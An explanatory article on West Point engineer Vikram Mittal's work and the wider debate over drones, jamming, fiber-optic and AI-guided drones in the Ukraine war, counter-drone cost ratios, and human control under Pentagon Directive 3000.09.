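# Vikram Mittal on Military AI, Drones and Autonomous Weapons

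## Vikram Mittal's work and the terms of the debate

Vikram Mittal is an engineer and associate professor at the United States Military Academy at West Point who writes about military technology for *Forbes*. His articles on the war in Ukraine cover small drones, the radio jamming that armies use against them, and the laboratories and factories that develop and produce both. A drone is a crewless aircraft, vehicle or boat that a person operates remotely or that runs on its own software. Small flying drones now cost about $2,000 each and can destroy equipment worth millions, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the arguments in this field arise from that price gap and concern how to stop such drones, how much of an attack to hand over to software, and who can build enough drones.

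### From engines to drones

Mittal holds a bachelor's degree in aeronautics from Caltech, a research master's in engineering sciences from Oxford and a doctorate in mechanical engineering from MIT. West Point's *Dr Vik Mittal*, the academy's newest page on him, lists him as director of the Systems Engineering Program, a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve and a combat veteran. It says his *Forbes* work began in 2020. Older biographies still circulate, and one of them, West Point's *Vikram Mittal*, lists him as a major and a civilian advisor to the same program.

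Mittal came to drones after working on engines and power systems. His doctorate, which he finished in 2009, dealt with fuel octane numbers and engine performance, according to a biography from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute. He then designed power systems for robots at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts. Rankless' *Vikram Mittal*, an automated publication profile, credits him with 35 papers and 343 citations, with engines and batteries as the most frequent topics, though automated counts are rough. This background shows in his military papers, which keep returning to what a device weighs and how long its batteries last.

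### What a combat simulation can tell

Most of Mittal's military research uses combat simulation, which models a fight. In *Combat Simulation to Support the Conceptual Design of Equipment* (2020), Mittal, Webb and colleagues use body armor to explain why this is useful. A heavier plate could stop more bullets but also slow the soldier wearing it, making him easier to hit where the plate doesn't cover him, so that more soldiers die overall. Testing the plate alone wouldn't reveal this problem, and commanders don't want to discover it in combat.

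Simulations come in three types. Live simulations put real soldiers with real equipment on a training ground, and virtual ones put real soldiers into something like a video game. In constructive simulations the soldiers are software too, so an analyst can test a device that nobody has built. Mittal's usual tool, the Infantry Warrior Simulation (IWARS), is constructive. The analyst gives it a map, a database of how well each soldier and piece of equipment performs, and friendly, enemy and civilian figures with routes and behaviors. Because chance affects every fight, the analyst runs the same one about a hundred times and averages the results. The usual outputs are survivability (here, the percentage of friendly soldiers who live), lethality (the percentage of enemies killed) and the rate of mission success.

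One of these studies, *Modeling the Effects of a Cyber-Attack on the Tactical Edge* (about 2018), by Mittal, Lesinski and Dabkowski, bears directly on drones. It simulates a nine-soldier squad moving through a town where four enemies wait in ambush on the main street. The squad first flies a small surveillance drone down that street. When the video is clear, the squad leader sees the ambush and takes a side street. The enemies have to leave their positions to chase the squad, which wins all 100 runs and loses an average of 3.07 soldiers. In the other version, the enemies add enough radio noise to the drone's video to hide themselves, but too little to make the squad leader distrust it, so the squad takes the main street. It still wins 89 percent of the runs, but loses an average of 5.21 soldiers, more than half its strength.

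The paper keeps the fight apart from the question of whether the attack on the video comes off at all. That probability is the chance that the enemy detects the drone's signal multiplied by the chance that he manages to exploit it:

P(success) = P(detection) × P(exploitation)

Expected losses then lie on a straight line between the two results. If the attack works half the time, the squad loses about 4.14 soldiers per mission on average.

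The difference between 3.07 and 5.21 is far larger than chance would produce over a hundred runs, so it is a solid result about the model. But the modelers wrote the deception into the scenario, so the simulation estimates the harm done when a squad leader believes a false picture, not how often one would believe it. On that question, Mittal and colleagues argue from circumstances: low-flying drones are noisy, anyone can buy a jammer, and most drones of the time could neither detect jamming nor overcome it. The more durable point is that a little interference can do more harm than a lot, because a leader whose screen goes dead at least knows he has lost the feed.

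In the 2020 study, the friendly side has the electronic weapons instead. The study adds one of four tools to each of four infantry missions in a town. The table shows survivability as a percentage.

| Mission | No tool | Cutting a building's power | Locating enemy radios | Jamming | Intercepting messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 56.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 67.9 | 72.9 |
| Ambush | 34.4 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 38.7 | 48.7 |
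| Combat patrol | 45.0 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| Destroying a bunker | 44.2 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 55.4 | 49.2 |

Locating enemy radios is the best option in three of the four missions, and the paper recommends it if the Army can afford only one tool. Jamming is best against the bunker, but the equipment is heavy for a soldier who already carries more than 100 pounds. A simple radio runs for ten hours on a pound of batteries, while a jammer can use a pound an hour.

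I would not lean hard on that ranking.

The modelers represented radio location as a perfect sensor that gave friendly soldiers continuous knowledge of enemy positions, while jamming only lowered the odds that an enemy message got through. Mittal and colleagues compared the scenarios without these tools to reports from training exercises and found a good match. The tools did not yet exist in a form that anyone could test, so the team asked infantry officers whether the results with them looked right, which meant using expert opinion to check assumptions that also came from experts.

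Neither study allows soldiers to learn from one run to the next, as real soldiers do. Mittal and James Fenn address this in *Using combat simulations to determine tactical responses to new technologies on the battlefield* (2026). They put soldiers into a virtual simulation against quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) carrying grenades, watched how the soldiers' behavior changed, and then wrote the new behavior into IWARS. The drones disrupted the soldiers' operations at first, but after seven iterations the soldiers had changed their tactics to reduce the disruption. The technical advantage shrank in the study even though the technology stayed the same, but seven rounds in a simulator are a poor guide to how many weeks the same adjustment takes at the front.

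### Batteries, bridges and cadets

Mittal does much of his drone work with cadets through their final-year projects. The program of West Point's *General Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference* (2026) lists him as chair of the military modeling and simulation track. He also co-authored two projects there, one on ground sensors that work with drones and one on autonomous bridges and rafts for river crossings.

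The cadets from the bridge project also worked on how a drone might attack such a bridge. In *Designing Military Vehicles for a Battlefield Characterized by Drones*, Ells, Werntz and colleagues (2026) break a vehicle's job into a sequence of activities and work through what a hostile drone could do at each step. They score every possible attack for likelihood and severity, and base design requirements on the worst-scoring ones. Because small drones carry small charges, the interfaces, where one part of the system meets another, need protection first.

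Counter-drone defense involves detecting drones and stopping them with jamming, guns, missiles, lasers or other drones. *Evaluating Different Power Solutions for Medium Caliber, Counter-Drone Rounds* (2023), which Mittal co-wrote with Aguilar, Carpenter and others, argues for a gun in the near term because drones are getting better at resisting jamming but have little defense against a 30 mm shell. However, a shell that tracks its target or explodes close to it needs a battery, and the current one, which workers assemble largely by hand, costs $180.

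The team scored seven batteries on shelf life, monthly supply, size, performance in the cold, voltage and current. Each measure has a weight, such as 100 for shelf life, 65 for supply and 25 for voltage. The current battery scored highest, at 82.18. A $5 lithium cell scored 68.03 at one thirty-sixth of the current battery's price. The main drawback of the cheap cells is their shelf life of about ten years, since Army rules require twenty. The team argues that drones will have changed so much in ten years that the shell would be obsolete anyway. The argument is good, but the military had never used the cheap cells, and they would require a new layout inside the shell.

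### How much weight his commentary can bear

The *Forbes* articles are commentary by an engineer with military experience, and they draw on published material. For example, Mittal (2024), in *Ukraine Is Now Dominating The Drone And Electronic Warfare Domains*, relied on accounts of the fighting and a ten-year-old study from the research institute RAND, with no reporting of his own from the front. The articles do not state Army policy. Even the academic paper on batteries includes a note that its views are not those of West Point, the Army or the Defense Department.

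Outlets that pass on Mittal's articles tend to give him grander titles. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a Ukrainian outlet's summary of his piece on detecting cable-guided drones, calls him a "defense correspondent". On the Russian side, www1.ru (2025) cites him as a "military expert". A reader of either could easily mistake a secondhand account for a witness's. Mittal has the expertise to explain why a radio link fails or how much weight a battery adds to a soldier's load, but when he judges which army is ahead, he depends on public reports, many of which originate with one of the two armies.

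### One drone and its signals

Most of the technical vocabulary can be explained with one example, an FPV ("first-person view") drone flying toward an armored vehicle. FPV drones are small and cheap, and they often carry explosives into their targets. The pilot, perhaps five kilometers away, steers the drone using live video from its camera. Both the pilot's commands and the video are sent by radio. The drone may also use satellite signals, such as GPS, to determine its position.

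Jamming means drowning out a radio link with stronger signals. What counts is which signal is stronger at the receiving antenna, and in open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance. For a jammer on the vehicle and a pilot using similar antennas and the same frequencies, the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is

J/S = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

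If a jammer has ten times the pilot's power, the jamming-to-signal ratio is 0.1 when the drone is 500 meters from the pilot and 5 kilometers from the vehicle, and the commands get through easily. The ratio rises to 1,000 when the drone is 5 kilometers from the pilot and 500 meters from the vehicle, which is when the pilot most needs to steer.

If the command link fails, the pilot can no longer control the drone, which may hover, land or fly on and miss, depending on its settings. The pilot may still have a clear view from its camera. If the video fails, the pilot can still control the drone but cannot see where to send it. A jammer on the vehicle may not block the video, because it has to reach the pilot's antenna five kilometers away. *West Point Cadets Research Encrypting, Decoding Drone Feeds* (2026), from the West Point Association of Graduates, explains that many FPV drones also use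 cheap analog cameras, which jamming affects less. The security of analog signals had long been a low priority, and two cadets have been looking for a way to encrypt the feeds.

Losing the satellite signal matters least when a pilot can see the vehicle and steer by eye. It matters much more for heavier attack drones that navigate by satellite. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports that most of Russia's heavier attack drones navigated this way early in the war in Ukraine, and that jammers could ground or misdirect both them and radio-controlled FPV drones. Spoofing is a subtler attack that sends the drone to the wrong place by feeding its receiver a false signal that it accepts as real.

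Electronic warfare is the wider term for using radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment, and for protecting against the same. It puts drone pilots themselves at risk, because the transmitter that steers a drone also reveals the pilot's position.

Fiber-optic drones avoid much of this trouble. 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber* describes how a thin glass fiber unwinds from a spool as the drone flies and connects it to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. Robert Tollast of RUSI, a defense institute in London, adds that the connection holds at longer distances and behind obstacles that would block radio. But the fiber can tangle or break.

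Software offers another way to overcome jamming. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target while the link still works, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Human control is the part people keep in the decision to use force, from approving each strike to supervising with the power to stop it. A decision-support system sorts information and suggests actions, such as attacking a particular vehicle, but a person decides and the system does not control the drone.

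"Loitering munition" and "swarm" are also easy to misuse. A loitering munition flies over an area until a target is found and then dives into it, whereas the FPV drone in this scene already had a target, the vehicle, when it launched. The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so ten FPV drones flown by ten pilots are not a swarm.

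## The contest between drones and jamming in Ukraine

On August 21, 2024, fifteen days after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, Mittal argued in *Forbes* that Ukraine was now "dominating" both drones and electronic warfare. He begins with Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, when Russian forces jammed Ukrainian communications, located units by their radio signals and used drones to strike them. Russia used much the same methods when it launched the full-scale invasion in 2022, and expanded its use of long-range Shahed attack drones and Lancet loitering munitions. According to the Kyiv Post's summary of the article, Russian jamming worked well at first but became less effective as Ukraine adopted newer equipment and tactics. Mittal attributes the change partly to Ukrainian commercial firms outpacing Russia's older arms plants, but his evidence that Ukraine had pulled ahead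 comes from the battlefield.

According to the article, Ukraine adapted faster than Russia and had come to dominate. But an army can adapt faster than its opponent for two years and still not dominate, if the opponent can copy its changes or find a way around them.

### The Kursk tactic

Mittal describes the Ukrainian advance in Kursk as a cycle:

1. Electronic warfare disables the Russian drones in an area.
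2. Ukrainian drones fly in, find the Russian positions and strike them.
3. Ground troops move up and secure the area.
4. The force repeats the process on the next stretch of ground.

The order matters because a defender without surveillance drones can't see the attack forming, and one without FPV drones lacks a cheap way to hit the vehicles as they approach. But a jammer blocks every link on its frequencies, including friendly ones, so the attackers have to jam frequencies that their own drones don't use, or switch the jammer off before those drones arrive. Jamming also fades with distance, so equipment that stops drones over one village does little at the next, and the attackers have to keep repeating the cycle.

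Mittal calls the Ukrainian drones in this account "swarms". *A Novel Approach to Quantifying Counter Drone System Effectiveness Against UAS Swarms*, a paper on a German Aerospace Center simulation, lists both coordinated behavior and overwhelming numbers as reasons a swarm can get through a defense. The Kursk tactic does not require coordination, so it is safer to read "swarms" here as "many drones".

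It is unclear how much of the advance the tactic explains. Another *Forbes* article from that month, which the news site Charter97 relayed under the headline "Electronic Blitzkrieg", also credited electronic warfare and drones, but said it was difficult to tell exactly what was happening. The offensive had also caught Russia by surprise, which would have helped Ukraine however it used its jammers. Even if the tactic worked against an unprepared defender for two weeks, that is little evidence that it would work against a prepared one.

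Russia repelled the incursion in March 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that tracks the fighting. The outcome of a seven-month campaign has many causes, so losing the ground doesn't prove that Ukraine had lost its technical lead. But one of the weapons Russia used there directly targeted the first step of the cycle.

### Drones on a cable

Russian forces flew fiber-optic drones before Ukraine did and used them to win back ground in Kursk, as Luxmoore and Nikolaienko reported in *How old-school tech is rewiring drone warfare in Ukraine* (2025). Because these drones have no radio link, Russian operators can still see an attacker's vehicles advancing even when the attacker runs jammers at full power.

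The fiber-optic cable also prevents the other main use of electronic warfare, locating the enemy by his transmissions, because the pilot sends out no radio control signal. Locating the enemy this way did best overall in Mittal's 2020 simulations.

404 Media dates the first Russian fiber-optic FPV drones to 2023. If that is right, Russia already had a way around Ukraine's jammers when Mittal declared Ukraine dominant. Euromaidan Press argues that Ukrainian jamming worked so well that it forced Russian developers to look for links it could not break. Mittal was probably right that Ukraine's jammers were very effective in 2024, but that effectiveness also made their advantage unlikely to last.

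Ukraine suffered heavy vehicle losses before it adopted the same technology. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that by August 2025, drone attacks had left the country acutely short of trucks, pickups and armored transport, and that crews were welding metal cages onto the vehicles they had. Ukrainian units began to rely more on ground robots to carry supplies.

In *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War judged that by August 2025 Russian drones were achieving part of the effect of battlefield air interdiction and helping Russian troops advance on key towns. Battlefield air interdiction means using airpower to hit targets a little way behind the front, such as supply trucks, to affect the fighting soon afterward. Neither side had managed this for three years because air defenses and electronic warfare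 were too dense. The institute's judgment is hard to reconcile with Ukrainian dominance a year after Mittal's article.

### Who leads in 2026

The advantage then seems to have shifted partly back to Ukraine. Ma (2026) wrote in *Fortune* in April that constant innovation had given Ukraine an edge on the battlefield and enabled it to deal major blows to Russia's army and economy. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War was more cautious in an undated comment to *Forbes*, giving Ukraine "a marginal upper hand in terms of technology and drone innovation."

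Other evidence from 2026 favors Russia. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia has been improving the larger "mothership" drones that carry smaller ones toward their targets and extending the range of its drone communications. Russia has also been looking for a substitute for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, to recreate the interdiction effects it achieved in January 2026. So at least some of Russia's advantage that winter depended on Starlink.

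In August 2024, the month of Mittal's article, Russia created Rubicon, a center for drone technology whose teams hunt Ukrainian drone crews, electronic warfare equipment and supply routes 10 to 40 kilometers behind the front. Russia also now spreads battlefield experience through its forces much faster than it did in 2022, although new equipment still reaches units unevenly, according to Statement's *Russia Learns to Adapt in Ukraine's Drone War* (2026), a summary of a later *Forbes* article. The Ukrainian drone commander Robert Brovdi says in the *Kyiv Independent* that Russia's drone forces have passed 100,000 people, but he doubts that Russia can command them centrally. The paper also notes reports that Rubicon's quality has slipped as it has grown.

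These assessments partly conflict because they measure different things. Ma looks at damage to the Russian army and economy, Barros at technology, and the institute's work on interdiction at whether Ukrainian trucks reach the front. A side can lead on one measure and trail on another in the same month. Results also depend on the weather. Ukrainian soldiers told the Institute for the Study of War that cloud and rain in the autumn of 2025 limited their drone flights and let larger groups of Russian soldiers get through near Pokrovsk.

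"Marginal upper hand" fits this evidence much better than "dominating". Mittal was right that Ukraine had adapted quickly and that a lead in equipment could vanish within a couple of years. But he was wrong to treat the position in August 2024 as more settled than his own account of the war justified, since Russia had held a commanding lead in 2014 and lost it. The Australian Army Research Centre draws a more durable lesson, that countries willing to shorten their innovation cycle are best placed for future wars. Mittal's later articles are closer to this view. By mid-2025 he was predicting that each side would keep adjusting to the other, and he did not name a winner.

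### Why jamming is no longer enough

Well before fiber-optic drones became common, Mittal doubted that jamming would be enough. In 2021, he, Vincent and Morales favored a 30 mm shell as the best near-term defense. Aguilar and colleagues took up the same idea in 2023 because drones were getting better at resisting jamming. They also noted that shells that miss come down somewhere else, and that a drone's software could learn to detect and dodge incoming rounds. Tracking, fuses that go off near the target and self-destruct mechanisms reduce those risks, but they are also why each shell needs a costly battery.

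In January 2025 Mittal wrote about how to detect fiber-optic drones, which radio detectors miss. He noted that the spool of fiber adds weight, so the propellers have to produce more thrust and make more noise. The fiber is hard to see in visible light but reflects infrared. According to Euromaidan Press's account of his article, the Ukrainian company Kara Dag combined these two clues. Directional microphones pick up the sound of the drone, while infrared lasers sweep the sky so that infrared cameras can detect the fiber's reflection.

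That only detects the drone, and someone still has to stop it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists physical barriers and, as a last resort, shotguns, along with radar tripwires and acoustic sensors for warning. For a while, Ukrainian troops could spot the fibers glinting in the sun and follow them back to the Russian pilots, sometimes kilometers away. According to Trench Art's *Ukraine Found a Way to Beat Russia's Unjammable Drones*, this stopped working because so many old fibers now litter the busiest battlefields that nobody can tell which one to follow.

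Drones that still use radio have become harder to jam too. In a mesh network, drones relay signals for one another, so a command can reach a distant drone in short hops. According to the jamming formula, if the nearest relay is 5 kilometers away and the pilot is 50, a relay with the pilot's transmitting power delivers a signal a hundred times stronger, and the jammer needs a hundred times the power to block it. If one drone goes down, the others can route the signal around it. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports that long-range Russian attack drones over Kyiv now carry cameras and mesh links for precision strikes. Onboard software can also steer a drone through the last stretch of its flight without the link.

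Jamming remains useful, and in 2026 the Institute for the Study of War still urged Ukraine's partners to buy more electronic warfare systems alongside weapons that physically destroy drones. Mittal's mid-2025 article on improved Shaheds includes figures that help show what each contributes. At the time, Ukraine jammed low-flying drones, used jets and helicopters against higher ones, and placed mobile machine-gun teams near the cities. Euromaidan Press gives his numbers for two attacks.

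| Date | Drones launched | Jammed | Shot down | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2025 | 61 | 15 | 46 | 0 |
| June 25, 2025 | 71 | 20 | 32 | 19 |

Mittal attributed the decline to "a shift in both technology and tactics". Russia had armored the engines and moved the fuel tanks out of the wings. It flew Shaheds in pairs, one low and one high, so that the lower drone hid the other from radar, and it used Lancets to attack the Ukrainian gun crews. Most of these changes made the drones harder to shoot down, and the breakdown supports his explanation. The share of drones shot down fell from 75 to 45 percent, while jamming stopped about a quarter on both dates (25 and 28 percent).

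Still, he was comparing two attacks five months apart. Euromaidan Press reported that by mid-July Ukrainian officials put the interception rate back above 86 percent. But Russia had launched as many as 728 drones in a single night, and with 86 percent intercepted, about a hundred would get through.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Large attacks make the price of air defenses matter as well as their accuracy. Air Force Times (2026) reported that by mid-2025, waves of Shahed drones were overwhelming Ukraine's missile-based defenses. Ukraine turned to interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that hunt other drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) reports that Ukrainians now regard the Shahed as well understood and easily defeated, and that they use interceptors alongside truck-mounted machine guns and armed aircraft.

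A simple ratio shows whether a defense is affordable:

cost ratio = (price of one interceptor × shots per kill) ÷ price of the drone

Below one, the defender spends less than the attacker. Fortune (2026) puts a Shahed at roughly $30,000 and a Ukrainian interceptor at $1,000 to $2,000. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council gives interceptors a success rate above 60 percent. At exactly 60 percent, a kill takes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, interceptors on average. With the $2,000 model, the ratio is

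($2,000 × 1.67) ÷ $30,000 ≈ 0.11

The defender spends 11 cents on interceptors for every dollar of Shahed destroyed. Other published prices change that ratio, but the interceptor still costs less than the Shahed. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, puts the Shahed at up to $50,000, while Euromaidan Press puts interceptors at up to $5,000 and a Patriot missile at $3.3 million.

| Weapon | Price per shot | Shots per kill | Price of target | Cost ratio |
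|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor, best case | $1,000 | 1.67 | $50,000 | 0.03 |
| Interceptor, worked example | $2,000 | 1.67 | $30,000 | 0.11 |
| Interceptor, worst case | $5,000 | 1.67 | $30,000 | 0.28 |
| Patriot missile, if it never misses | $3,300,000 | 1 | $30,000 | 110 |

With the $2,000 interceptor, crews could miss fourteen times out of fifteen and still spend no more than the Shahed cost. Alexey Rogozin, a former head of the Russian aircraft maker Ilyushin, conceded in 2025, "Now it is more expensive to attack than to defend."

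However, the success rate comes from a government that promotes these weapons, and the ratio leaves out the cost of radar, crews and training. The council itself claims a much smaller saving, saying that downing a Shahed with an interceptor costs over 25 times less than with a Western missile, whereas the interceptor in the worked example is about 990 times cheaper than a Patriot. The council may have had a cheaper missile in mind, or counted costs beyond the interceptor itself. The ratio also leaves out the value of what the Shahed would have hit, and a Patriot fired at a $30,000 drone can be worth its price if it saves a power station.

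Against a $2,000 FPV drone, the same interceptor gives a cost ratio of 1.67, meaning the defender spends more than the attacker. Guns look better here if their ammunition is cheap, so the price of the battery in Mittal's 30 mm shell matters. At the current $180 each, the batteries in eleven shells cost about as much as the drone. With the $5 cells his team considered, the same money would buy batteries for 400 shells.

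Ukraine needs enough interceptors as well as affordable ones. In 2025, Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones, while Lockheed Martin produced a record 600 of its newest Patriot missiles, or one for every 90 drones. At a 60 percent success rate, stopping all 54,000 drones with interceptors alone would take about 90,000 interceptors. Ukraine says it made 100,000 in a year, but Russia launched nearly 19,000 attack drones over the following winter, and a full year at that pace would require about 127,000 interceptors. Ukraine has to build more interceptors or stop the remaining drones with guns and jamming.

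## Autonomous drones, AI targeting and human control

Jamming disrupts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack without that link is much harder to stop. Mittal touches on this only briefly, arguing in his August 2024 article that drones and electronic warfare should draw on commercial advances in autonomy, artificial intelligence and data science. He says Russia's slow procurement hinders this and is one reason Russia lost its edge. A search found no article in which he discusses autonomous weapons, AI targeting or human control, so the arguments on those subjects must come from other people.

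Slow procurement does not seem to have kept Russia behind in AI drones. At first Russia did seem to trail Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine still led in software, partly because it had more engineers to draw on. But Russian strike drones with AI appeared near Sumy in February 2025 and then spread along the eastern front, according to Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine's electronic warfare* (2025). Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, thought Russia was making better use of AI drones than Ukraine. This is only one person's judgment, but a Ukrainian official has little reason to flatter Russia.

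### Why jamming pushes pilots toward software

The jamming formula shows how much of the flight the software has to take over. Suppose an armored vehicle carries a jammer with ten times the pilot's power, the pilot is 5.5 kilometers away, and the command link survives until the jamming is 100 times stronger than the pilot's signal. The link then fails when the drone is about 1.3 kilometers from the vehicle. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour needs 47 seconds to cover that distance. In that time, a truck driving at half the drone's speed moves about 650 meters, so a drone that holds its course will miss.

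Machine vision solves this by letting the drone store an image of the target and track the target as it moves. Both armies have worked on it since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025). In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Mex said he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometers away and couldn't have done it without the extra guidance. Fiber-optic drones also avoid jamming, but they have to drag a cable.

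The pilot still has to see the target before the link fails. On a typical wide-angle camera, a truck 1.3 kilometers away is only a few pixels across. A jammer ten times stronger would cut the link at 2.75 kilometers, before the pilot had anything to lock onto. Armies can extend the link with relay drones, give up the attack, or let the software look for a target by itself. Jamming therefore creates demand first for software that steers the drone and, as the jamming gets stronger, for software that chooses the target.

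### Where the person's decision drops out

"AI drone" can refer to any of four functions, which leave people with different decisions.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous navigation | Flies the drone to an area without a pilot's commands | What to attack, and whether to attack at all |
| Target recognition | Marks objects that look like trucks, tanks or soldiers | Whether the mark is right, and which object to attack |
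| Terminal guidance | Steers the drone to an object that the pilot has chosen | The target, but with no way to call off the attack once the link fails |
| Target selection | Chooses which object to attack | Where and when to launch, and what kinds of object the drone may attack |

People no longer decide on each particular target once a drone selects its own, but they can lose the ability to call off an attack even when they chose the target themselves. *Ukranian Drones* describes a Ukrainian Bumblebee drone attacking a building in Borysivka in 2025. Its crew lost control during the approach, and the drone kept adjusting its own heading and speed until it hit an exterior wall. People had chosen the building, but nobody could have stopped the drone if a civilian had walked out in the last seconds.

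A drone that can navigate, recognize targets and steer already has every part that an autonomous weapon needs. It is not one only because its software requires a person to confirm the target, and a programmer can remove that requirement without changing the hardware. Current practice is already close to autonomous targeting. Mex can set a rough waypoint several kilometers away and let the software home in once the drone's camera detects a vehicle, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. This is terminal guidance if he saw the vehicle beforehand, but the software is choosing the target if he knew only that vehicles use the road.

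Software from the company Swarmer lets small groups of Ukrainian drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. But in 2024, GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* described people signing off on the strikes.

In 2025, drones still rarely selected targets entirely on their own. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and says human oversight remains critical when a drone attacks. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War judged that machine-vision drones still needed people to tell targets apart.

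### How often AI drones hit

The most quoted figures come from CSIS, which found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although on those figures it could be anywhere from 3.5-fold to eightfold. In 2024 GZERO Media reported an estimate by Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Ukraine's defense-technology program Brave1, that drones were hitting 30–50 percent of their targets and could reach 80 percent with AI. Kirichenko (2025), an analyst writing for the US Army War College in October 2025, gave the same figures but said AI had already achieved the increase.

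| Source | Hit rate without AI | Hit rate with AI | Improvement | Drones per hit, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GZERO Media, 2024 (forecast) | 30–50% | 80% | 1.6–2.7 times | 2–3.3, then 1.25 |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5–8 times | 5–10, then 1.25–1.4 |
| Kirichenko, October 2025 | 30–50% | about 80% | 1.6–2.7 times | 2–3.3, then 1.25 |

The sources nearly agree on how well drones with AI perform but differ on how poorly drones perform without it. Performance without AI depends on the jamming, the weather and the pilot, so an army could report a large or small improvement from the same software by choosing where to measure it. There is also some reason to doubt a figure that was first given as a forecast and later reported, unchanged, as a result.

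Euromaidan Press, summarizing a *Forbes* report by David Hambling, says that developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate while frontline commanders reported mixed results and human pilots remained better. Both accounts could be right if the developers counted only attacks in which the software had a clear view. The Gaze reports that performance varies with weather, visibility and interference, and the analyst Samuel Bendett says in International Policy Digest that early autonomy adapts poorly when conditions change fast. Enemy soldiers can also be expected to change conditions deliberately with camouflage, decoys and smoke, just as soldiers in Mittal and Fenn's simulation adapted to grenade-carrying drones.

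Even the smaller improvement would be worth paying for. The cost per hit is the drone's price divided by its hit rate, so a $2,000 drone that hits 40 percent of the time costs $5,000 per hit. If AI raises the rate to 80 percent, the guidance module could add up to $2,000 to the drone's price without increasing the cost per hit.

The results from 2026 are more impressive but harder to turn into a success rate, because nobody has published how many drones Ukraine launched. *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes Hornet drones attacking trucks on the highways between Russia and Crimea. The monitoring group Oko Gora documented more than 60 burned trucks and fuel tankers on two of those highways in three weeks. *Ukraine uses AI-guided drones to disrupt Russian supply lines*, a BBC Verify report by Copeland and Brown, says the analyst Clément Molin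 confirmed the destruction of 150 vehicles more than 20 kilometers behind the front. The Hornets also use Starlink, so the software isn't solely responsible for these results.

The software also finds targets more easily on the highways. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that AI systems need a lot of frontline training data. On forested fronts such as Kharkiv, trees and shadows can confuse them, while a truck on an open road stands out. When Kirichenko watched Hornet crews at work in 2025, target recognition software put markers on their screens to help them search, but a person still chose the target.

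The Institute for the Study of War was therefore right in June 2025 that no revolution had arrived, at least in the sense of drones choosing their own targets at scale. A year later, software that only assisted pilots was helping to wreck supply convoys far behind the front. The software's military value depended much less on full autonomy than talk of a revolution had suggested.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

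The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Dawes (2023), in *Killer robots are the future of warfare and the 'inevitable next step'*, took its revision on January 25, 2023 as a sign that the United States was intensifying its commitment to autonomous weapons. The revised directive did not ban them, but it required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counted as appropriate depended on the weapon and the situation.

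Under this standard, a commander may exercise judgment by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kinds of target, without anyone having to approve each strike. The directive also required realistic testing, and that weapons be designed to end an attack or request instructions if they can't stay within the commander's limits. Senior officials had to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense could waive the review if there was an urgent military need.

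The directive exempted drones with terminal guidance from the senior review because a person has chosen the target, which makes them "semi-autonomous" under its definitions. It also exempted supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The 2012 version addressed jamming, when armies are tempted to let weapons pick new targets themselves. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not do so when it lost communications.

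### The case for letting software decide

The oldest argument for autonomy is speed. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* discusses "hyperwar", in which machines act faster than people can follow and people only observe as drones fight drones. The argument is convincing for an interceptor closing on a Shahed, where a second's delay means a miss and the target has no one aboard. It is much weaker when the target is a truck on a highway or a building that will still be there in ten minutes. The directive's exemption for defensive systems roughly follows this division.

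A stronger argument is that if jamming cuts the link to the operator, a drone that needs last-moment approval can't attack. Beskrestnov expects jamming to eventually cover all of Russia as well as Ukraine, forcing long-range drones to navigate without satellites, and he thinks it is only a matter of time before Shaheds use AI to identify targets. But planners can choose a fixed target, such as a power station, before launch. An army that loses the link has to leave the choice of target to the drone only when the target is mobile or unknown at launch.

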